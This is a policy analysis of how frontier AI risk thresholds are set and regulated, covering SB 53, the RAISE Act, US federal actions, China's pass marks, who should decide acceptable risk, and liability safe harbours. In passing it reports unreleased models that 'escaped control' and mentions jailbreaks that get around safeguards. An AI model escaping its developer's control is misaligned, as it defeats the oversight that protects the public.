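California's law covers fewer models than the EU's because its compute threshold is ten times higher, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the compute threshold. US government testers had found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

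California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Legislature did not specify any of these thresholds, so each developer decides whether to have one tier or several and what level of capability each represents.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk partly by its likelihood, since the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but it puts no number on either word. The words determine which dangers a developer must assess and write about, not which models it may release. A company could find that its model poses a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths, publish a summary of that finding, and release the model without breaking the statute, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

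Under California's law, dangerous information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", a category that includes the models behind chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that the information was already available. Companies have set this baseline in different ways, and California's is stricter than Meta's 2025 test, which took rivals' models into account. But it applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer may still write a framework that lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor does.

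The statute affects thresholds mainly by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the statute gives no one the power to block a release.

Under a law that holds companies to their own promises, one company might promise not to release its model until outside experts agree that the safeguards work, while another with an equally dangerous model promises only to consult its board. If both consult their boards and release without going to outside experts, only the first breaks the law, although the public faces the same danger from each.

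A company in this position has a legal reason to promise less. It can also change its promises if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. California's governor had already signed SB 53 when Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026, and the statute did not require Anthropic to keep it. The law can, however, stop a company from quietly applying a looser threshold than the one on its website.

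According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts gave the Attorney General power to make rules about the law's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology instead sends the Legislature recommendations each year, starting by January 2027. The department is to review who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models. The statute does not require it to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, or to give any view on how likely such a disaster may be.

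*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), makes the best case for this approach. Policymakers face what it calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules.

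On this view, it is reasonable to start without an official limit. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they treat the level of detail that California demands in company frameworks as an open choice. The state will have little to verify if it accepts a framework that promises to reduce risk "appropriately". Requiring measurable thresholds would at least show the state how much capability each company tolerates, and it could then compare them. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in that choice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports under the law.

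### New York

New York's original RAISE Act went further than any of this. It required large developers to write a safety protocol and put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under a separate prohibition, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create such a risk. A company could therefore have followed its own protocol and still violated the act if the protocol was too weak.

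The New York State Senate also defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model as well as release to customers, with exceptions for work such as training and evaluation. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction as well as a penalty, so a judge could have stopped a release.

This prohibition set a risk threshold without a number. The act defined how severe the harm had to be, but described the likelihood only as "unreasonable". Companies would have first judged what was reasonable, but the Attorney General could have disputed their judgement, and a court would have made the final decision.

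Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article, including the ban, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

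Hochul's objection is partly justified if she meant the ban. A developer that estimated the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 per year could not have known from the word "unreasonable" whether it was allowed to release the model. But the legislature could have made the ban more precise by adding a maximum probability or telling an agency to set one. Instead, New York removed the ban and adopted California's wording on thresholds almost unchanged. The main difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds.

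The amended act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file there. The items the act lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file a complete one however dangerous its model is. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

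The office can also make rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring more reporting and publication. It could perhaps use this power to make developers state their thresholds more precisely. A rule that capped risk would be much harder to defend, because the act has developers define the thresholds and the New York State Senate removed the only provision that limited what they could release.

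Other states have followed California's approach more than that of the original RAISE Act. Illinois has approved a law similar to California's that also requires outside evaluation. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a "kill switch", a requirement to shut a model down fully if it exceeds certain risk thresholds. California's SB 1047 proposed one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

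### Federal measures in 2026

With frontier AI bills still pending in Congress, federal policy has come from the White House, which for a few weeks in spring 2026 seemed as if it might set an official test for release. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying a possible executive order so that future models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

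An order along those lines would have needed a standard of proof, and so an official view of how safe a model must be. According to CSIS, the order that the White House issued in June instead created only a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

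Early access is valuable because officials can find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. But a voluntary review cannot work as a threshold. A company may decline to take part, or it may disagree with officials about what a test result means, and there is no agreed level of risk to settle the dispute. Washington did not leave every decision to companies, however. In the same month as the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

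In September 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to give an internal team the authority to implement those controls. They also promised to hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team, and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

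All four promises concern how a company manages risk, and none limits how much risk it may take. The auditor can check whether a company has put its controls in place, but if those controls are built around a lax threshold, a good audit will only confirm that the company applies it carefully. Cato asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", and finds no answer in the commitment. "Robust" is as vague as "sufficiently" and "appropriately" in the companies' own frameworks.

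The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could perhaps act against a company that breaks the commitment, since it is a public promise. California's law works similarly, but it applies to every developer above a certain size, including new laboratories that have not signed the commitment.

Cato supports the voluntary approach, but its main worry is that the document doesn't limit what the government may do. The document doesn't specify which sanctions could follow a broken promise, or whether a company that passes its audit is safe from legal action. Companies might therefore benefit from an official threshold. Besides restricting companies, a published limit would restrict officials' power to punish those that stayed within it.

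### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has not passed a law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the cooperation of the companies that make them, but it is not a regulator, and its results on GPT-6 Astra did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. A government could set a threshold, review the one a company has chosen, or overrule it. The UK only reviews thresholds, and it needs the company's agreement to do so.

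China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public a service that can shape opinion. A technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 sets pass marks for these assessments. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse.

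China's pass marks break the pattern because they are official numerical thresholds that apply before a service reaches the public. But they mainly cover forbidden political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. Evaluators can measure these risks by counting bad answers in a sample, but they have no similar way to count near-catastrophes. A 95 per cent refusal rate also does not show how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, since a determined attacker may need only one of the answers that get through. The pass marks therefore show that a government can impose numerical standards on AI developers, but not that it can do so for the severe risks in Western frameworks.

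### Why lawmakers stop short of a limit

Ease of measurement partly explains this pattern. A developer knows how much computation it has used, and a court can establish how many people an incident killed. It is far harder to establish the probability that a new model will contribute to such an incident, as the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues recognised. California instructs its Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify when it reviews which models the law should cover.

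Yet New York's legislators passed a limit without solving the measurement problem, leaving officials and courts to interpret the word "unreasonable". The limit was then removed in bargaining with the governor. CSIS likewise finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". It identifies four measures that recur across the laws and voluntary frameworks it compared, and a maximum level of risk is not among them. The four are writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing models for dangerous abilities and adopting safeguards.

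The companies' frameworks came first, and legislators built on them. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature observed that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It set out to fix the reporting, and a reporting requirement was easier to pass than a new limit. Under the law, each company still chooses its own threshold.

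## Who has the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable?

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals asked the leaders of the US Senate to have the government set safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving the job to companies. The organisations included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The group wanted mandatory, enforceable standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

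The signatories based their case mostly on the companies' conduct. They cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, the accounts of several whistleblowers, and the companies' lack of openness about unreleased models that had escaped control. A company could answer those complaints by behaving better. Another argument for governments is that even an honest and careful company has no right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

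The letter did not specify how much risk the standards should allow. The Senate could follow its advice and still pass a list of procedures, as California did, and let each company choose its own threshold.

### The case for governments

The argument has four premises:

1. The public bears most of the danger from a frontier model.
2. How much danger is worth bearing is a value judgement.
3. Anyone who makes that judgement for other people needs authorisation from them or their representatives.
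4. Companies do not have this authorisation, and they profit from a lenient answer.

If all four are true, companies should not have the final say. This does not yet mean that governments should, because a government might be unable to do the job or might not represent the people in danger.

A frontier model can endanger many people besides its customers. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice. While US nuclear regulators can count the people living within 50 miles of a power plant, a threshold for AI may need no geographical limit, since companies offer their services worldwide, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The public also receives many of the benefits, and some go to people who never pay for a subscription, such as patients who get a new drug. Anyone deciding on the public's behalf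 would have to count these benefits as well as the risks.

Some company leaders think the danger is large. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). He was talking about the technology as a whole, so the figure is not a threshold for any model. Nobody has asked people whether they would accept those odds. Some might, if the benefits were large enough, and others would refuse.

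#### Can data show how much risk is acceptable?

If researchers could discover the acceptable level of risk, the choice would belong to whoever had the best data. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes two ways to find out what risks a society will accept. Researchers can analyse recorded statistics or survey people using psychological methods.

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that economic data reveal how much danger a society accepts in return for a benefit. For example, he estimated that four deaths a year were connected with each million-kilowatt conventional power station, and he used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear power. The method assumes that people have in some sense agreed to the risks they live with.

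In the 1970s, psychologists tested the assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits. However, they were willing to accept more risk from activities with greater benefits. A sample of 76 people from one organisation cannot show what Americans in general thought, but it does show that people can live with a risk without having accepted it.

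Starr also distinguished between risks people choose and risks that others impose on them. Most of the risk from a frontier model would be imposed. The level of risk people accept when driving or skiing would therefore be a poor guide to how much is acceptable from a frontier model, even if the accident statistics were perfect.

A survey alone cannot settle the matter either, because people disagree and someone has to decide how to combine their answers. Koessler and her co-authors identify three trade-offs that anyone setting a threshold has to make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about each of these trade-offs.

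A rule from Dutch nuclear regulation shows how a moral view can enter a formula. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the yearly probability may be at most:

1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths (N = 1) and 1 in a billion per year for 1,000 deaths (N = 100). A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths per year would divide by N instead of N², and allow the 1,000-death accident a probability of 1 in 10 million. The Dutch rule is 100 times stricter because it treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Many people share that view, but no measurement could prove it correct.

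Governments have made very different choices about how much risk to accept. Koessler and her co-authors cite a comparison in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Differences between the industries probably explain some of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

#### Who can authorise the decision?

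A surgeon needs a patient's consent before a risky operation. Nobody could get consent from everyone a frontier model might harm, so the practical substitute is a decision by representatives whom those people can vote out.

Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but they do so under speed limits and licensing rules that a legislature has approved, so the pedestrians' representatives have had a say in how much danger they face. Driving is therefore a weak example for a company that might object that people constantly impose risks on each other without asking.

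Companies can make a similar claim where the law requires them to write their own thresholds. California's legislators chose to let developers define what counted as too dangerous. This gives companies some authorisation, so the fourth premise is too strong as it stands. But the authorisation is limited, because the legislators did not approve any particular level of risk and they represent only Californians.

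Norway has a similar arrangement for offshore oil and gas. Its regulations require each operator to write its own criteria for the acceptable risk of a major accident, because they hold the operator fully responsible for controlling hazards. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) examines this practice using expected utility theory, which compares choices by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. It concludes that criteria written by industry would not generally serve society as a whole, and that if a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should write them.

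An invented example shows how the two can diverge without any dishonesty. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring the public another $3 billion in benefits. The release might also cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The developer is worth $500 billion, so that is the most it can lose. If everyone cares only about average gains and losses, the developer breaks even when the chance of disaster multiplied by $500 billion equals $2 billion:

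developer's limit = 2 ÷ 500 = 4 in 1,000

Society as a whole would gain $5 billion and could lose $10,000 billion:

society's limit = 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 in 1,000

The developer would accept a chance of disaster eight times as high as society would, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

A company can also be too cautious by the same calculation. If the public stood to gain $100 billion from the model, society's limit would rise to about 10 in 1,000, while the developer's would stay at 4 in 1,000. The developer would then hold back a model with a risk between those limits, even though the public had good reason to want it. So a company's threshold may be too strict or too lenient, but it is more likely to be too lenient when a disaster could cost far more than the company is worth.

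The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed also worried about leniency. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey. The concern that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold scored 1.44.

### What companies know

Companies have a strong claim based on what they know. They test models during training, see how customers use them and employ many of the researchers who study AI safety. They can also revise a threshold in weeks, while a legislature may need years.

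Companies also don't have to wait for a law. In December 2026, the Associated Press reported that several AI bills were circulating in Congress, with no consensus on their core ideas or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Developers were still releasing models. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, but they would rather have companies do it than nobody.

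This is a good reason for companies to set thresholds until someone with more authority does, but a weaker reason for governments to leave the job to them. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave little support (a score of −1.03) to the statement that companies alone should set thresholds for now, with governments eventually taking over.

The main reply to the companies is that knowing the size of a risk does not entitle anyone to accept it for other people. An engineer may know better than anyone that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. The people who live below it should listen to her about that number, but they have no reason to let her decide whether they should live with the risk, particularly if she owns the dam.

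Companies, too, have only part of the information needed to estimate the risk. According to Koessler and her co-authors, companies know about the capabilities and uses of their models, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and weak points in society's defences. In the invented bioweapons example, the amount of help a model could safely give depended heavily on whether 50 or 500 people a year attempted an attack. A security service is more likely than an AI developer to know which figure is closer to the truth.

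The argument from speed also applies to only part of setting thresholds. A new model or a new way of getting around safeguards may require an immediate change to a capability threshold, but it does not usually change how many deaths people are willing to risk. A legislature could set that limit and leave it unchanged for years while companies updated the tests based on it. Quick revision also let Anthropic relax its security standard eight days before first applying it.

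But a government entitled to set a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 must also be able to tell whether a model exceeds it. Otherwise it has to accept the developer's estimate, and Koessler and her co-authors warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators may have to make their own estimates, which takes staff, money and access to the models.

### Can governments do the job?

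The United States has little of this capacity. Its main body for testing frontier models, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). It has also lost staff.

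The centre has no permanent director. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Governments can choose to pay for more expertise, as Britain has with its institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. But more money would not immediately solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

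#### Political pressure

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The AP report does not describe any case in which the White House has changed a finding.

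How serious this is depends on what the White House tries to influence. If authority comes from voters, an elected president has a better claim than a government scientist to decide how much danger the country should accept, but not to decide what a test found. Suppose the centre discovered that a model could help a novice build a weapon, and the White House had it soften the report. Voters could not judge whether the president had accepted too much risk, because they would not know how large the risk was.

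Keeping the threshold secret would do similar damage. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. There are good reasons to keep some test results, such as instructions for making a pathogen, secret, but voters cannot approve or reject a limit they have never seen. Officials who restrict a model without publishing a threshold, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, lose much of the authority that an election gave them.

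#### Industry influence

Companies can also influence the people who write the rules (regulatory capture). President Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists with expertise in investing rather than testing models. Both stepped down in 2026, although Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council. Trump has since encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

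None of this proves capture. An administration may sincerely believe that light regulation is best, and lawmakers may copy company frameworks because they have nothing better to copy. But in a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 81 per cent of Democrats and independents and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). Demand Progress campaigns for stricter rules, so the poll's wording and timing deserve some caution.

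A threshold set by a government captured by the AI industry could be worse than no official threshold. When a company sets a lax limit for itself, everyone can see whose limit it is. If the government adopts the same limit, the company can claim that the public has approved it. For this reason, some participants in the OECD's public consultation wanted many different groups to help set thresholds.

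#### People outside the country

Most of the people an American threshold would affect cannot vote in American elections, because the United States has only about one in 25 of the world's people. A farmer in Kenya has as little say over Congress as she has over OpenAI's board, but an engineered epidemic could reach her as easily as it could reach someone in Ohio. If the people at risk must authorise the threshold, no national government represents enough of them to set it.

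National governments also compete with each other. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Companies use the same reasoning when they reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does. A government that fears falling behind could likewise choose a lenient threshold, and people in other countries would bear part of the added risk.

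This problem doesn't give companies a better claim than governments, because foreigners haven't authorised companies either. It is a reason for governments to reach an agreement with each other, which ministers promised in Seoul but never delivered. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that countries should harmonise their thresholds (1.14) and that intergovernmental organisations should have a say in them (1.19).

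Governments still have the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public has ways to correct their weaknesses. Voters can replace a captured government, legislators can fund a weak testing centre, and countries can negotiate with each other. The public has no comparable way to remove a company's directors or change their minds. But a government that kept its threshold secret and interfered with its own testers would have little more right to decide than a company.

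### What experts and voters prefer

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take their survey. Fewer than half did, and about 127 answered the question about who should set thresholds. These respondents preferred mixed panels to companies or governments acting alone. But they were indifferent to an arrangement between only companies and governments, such as one where governments set outer limits and each company sets its own thresholds within them (−0.03).

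When asked who should provide input, the same experts put academic and research institutions first (1.43) and the public last (0.66). People directly affected by the risks scored 1.04, slightly less than AI companies (1.12). As experts themselves, the respondents could be expected to favor consulting experts. Some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute. That would be a good reason not to ask the public how likely a model is to cause an epidemic, but they could still be asked how great a chance of one they would accept.

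*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", and that government, academia and civil society should both determine thresholds and oversee them. It also points out that bodies funded almost entirely by leading developers are not necessarily independent. A panel drawn from all these groups would bring in knowledge and interests that a ministry might miss. But academics and campaigners are not elected, so they would still need some other source of authority to decide how much danger other people should face.

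Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, studied whether thresholds would work rather than who should set them. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 responded, and fewer than 8 per cent of those worked in industry. The experts judged how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including weapons and disruption of critical sectors. One measure was "intolerable risk thresholds", which the researchers defined as limits set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, with companies prepared to immediately halt development and release if a model crossed one.

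Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts agreed that such thresholds would be effective, depending on the kind of risk, and 97 per cent thought them technically feasible. The researchers recommended thresholds as one of eight priority measures, but five of the others had higher effectiveness figures at both ends of the range. The researchers singled out three of those five: reporting safety incidents (70 to 91 per cent), risk assessments before release (70 to 86 per cent) and outside audits before release (62 to 87 per cent).

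These results are weaker evidence about governments than they may seem. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The condition of the American centre is a reason to doubt the last assumption. The researchers also did not ask about thresholds that companies set for themselves, so the survey cannot show that official ones would work better. Newman and colleagues appear to be referring to this survey when they write that experts rated thresholds among the best measures for reducing systemic risk. They add that experts thought the effectiveness of thresholds might depend on whether a legitimate third party identified them.

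Recent polls of Americans all cover broader questions than who should set a risk threshold. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported who 1,001 registered voters thought should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent). The gaps between the top three are within the poll's margin of error. The question also split government into three options but kept industry as one. The government options total 61 per cent, although someone who chose state governments might not want Congress or the president to oversee AI.

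By contrast, a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 let people favour both companies and the government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want the two to share responsibility for managing AI, and tend not to believe that companies alone will manage it responsibly. The Demand Progress poll found even less trust, with only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans trusting companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

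The public distrusts companies but does not have much trust in the people now running the government either. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, also from September 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either major party would handle it better than the other.

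## Should meeting an official threshold protect a company from liability?

If governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, a company that stays within their limit might expect protection from liability. Suppose a terrorist uses a company's model to plan a mass poisoning, and the victims' families sue the company. The company can show that its model met every official requirement when it was released. A court could dismiss the case for that reason, or it could ask whether a careful company would have done more.

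Lawyers call a rule that protects a company for meeting a stated standard a safe harbour. There are four main kinds, and they leave the families in very different positions:

| Kind of protection | What meeting the standard does for the company | What the families can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | It ends the case, usually with an exception for intentional harm | Sue only if the exception applies |
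| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the company was careful | Win by producing evidence that it was not |
| Evidence of care | It counts in the company's favour, but the court decides how much | Argue that a careful company would have done more |
| Protection from regulatory penalties only | It reduces or removes fines | Sue as if there were no safe harbour |

Protection from penalties does not shield a company from private lawsuits, but it can change how the company deals with officials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) follows the model of schemes in which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. These schemes make exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

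No American or European law sets a maximum level of risk for a frontier model, so there is no official risk threshold yet on which to base a safe harbour. Lawmakers have instead proposed to protect companies that obtain a private certificate, commission an audit or publish a safety plan.

### What American courts do now

Families suing an AI developer in the United States would probably claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes a bill that would have changed this rule for AI. The analysis points out that the law compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt.

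American courts usually treat a safety regulation as the least a company must do. A company that followed the regulation can tell the jury so, but the jury may still find it negligent. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, takes this position. Regulators write rules for typical cases, and a company may know about a danger they missed. But breaking a safety regulation often counts as negligence in itself.

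One way to decide whether a company should have done more is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a formula that some scholars use and others dispute. Conduct is negligent if:

P × L > B

P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Courts have usually treated B as the burden of the precaution, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes it as the expected utility of the conduct. It warns that developers may claim AI agents are so useful that their benefits outweigh even large risks. If B is the burden of the precaution, that argument fails whenever an easy safeguard would have removed the risk and kept the benefits.

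A developer could also argue that the terrorist, not the developer, caused the deaths. If a user jailbreaks a model, a court may find that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. Otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and escape liability because somebody got past them.

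#### How federal law can override a lawsuit

Negligence is mostly state law, and federal law can override it, which lawyers call preemption. Whether it does depends heavily on how Congress words the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, and Congress had barred states from imposing different safety "requirements" on medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled that a negligence verdict would impose such a requirement, so the patient could not sue over the approved design.

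A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep the damages a jury awarded her, even though the same agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had written no similar clause for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency.

A federal threshold for AI could therefore give companies nearly full immunity even if Congress never explicitly granted it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent verification organisations to review frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft package it came from would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, but leave in place general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Negligence law comes largely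 from judges rather than statutes, so a company sued over weak safeguards might argue, as Medtronic did, that a verdict against it would be a state rule about how to build its product.

### How protection changes what a company spends

An invented example shows how much the kind of protection matters. Suppose a model's safeguards meet the official threshold and leave a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion of harm. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) is $100 million. The company could spend another $60 million to cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to $20 million.

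The extra safeguards would prevent $80 million of expected harm for $60 million, so society would be better off if the company bought them. A court that used the formula above, with B as the cost of the safeguards, would find the company negligent for not buying them. The table shows what the company would expect to pay if it were liable for any harm its model caused, if it had full immunity, and if it were liable but could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt.

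| The company's position | Expected cost without the extra safeguards | Expected cost with them | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $60 million + $20 million = $80 million | Yes |
| Full immunity | $0 | $60 million | No |
| Full liability, but it can pay only $5 billion | $50 million | $60 million + $10 million = $70 million | No |

Weaker protection can have the same effect as immunity. Suppose the company can pay damages in full, but the law presumes it took reasonable care, so victims would win only half the time. The extra safeguards would then cost $60 million and save the company $40 million in expected damages, so it would not buy them. It would do so only if victims had at least a three in four chance of winning.

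The last row shows that removing immunity isn't enough if a disaster could bankrupt the company. In this example, liability alone gives the company a financial reason to buy the safeguards only if it has at least $7.5 billion to lose. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that tort law cannot prevent every disaster, and needs regulation alongside it, because courts award damages only after the harm.

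Insurance might fill part of the gap, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to demand better safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which explores whether insurance could regulate frontier developers, reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI dangers seen so far. This is weak evidence of how insurance would handle a $10 billion disaster, because no incident recently disclosed by a leading developer had caused even $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

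So far the example has assumed a lax threshold. If officials set it at 0.2 per cent instead, a safe harbour could help. Without one, a company that can pay $7 billion expects to lose $70 million if it skips the extra safeguards and $74 million if it buys them, so it skips them. If buying them brought full immunity, its cost would fall to $60 million and it would buy them.

An ideal negligence court would have the same effect, because it would find that a company with the extra safeguards had been careful and owed nothing. The advantage of the safe harbour is that the company doesn't have to rely on a future court to agree. But under either rule, the company would pay nothing to victims of the remaining 0.2 per cent risk.

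### The case for a safe harbour

AI developers can't easily predict how much care a future court will consider enough, because there are few decided cases and little settled practice to go by. A jury would also judge them with hindsight. After an attack, the safeguard that would have stopped it is obvious and may look cheap, even though the company had to choose beforehand among many safeguards against many possible attacks. With a published threshold, the company would know what the law requires while it still had time to comply.

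A company may also hesitate to look for problems if victims can later use what it finds against it. An audit that uncovers a flaw creates a record that the company knew about it. If an attacker exploits the flaw before the company fixes it, that record may be the victims' best evidence. A safe harbour that rewards companies for finding, disclosing and correcting flaws would give them less reason to avoid looking. Protection from penalties may be enough to encourage reports to officials, but companies would still fear lawsuits.

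*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for giving developers liability protection in exchange for oversight. Governments would authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, but would remain subject to civil rights and consumer protection law. Harm caused by a model that escaped its developer's control would apparently not be covered, since no customer would have misused the model.

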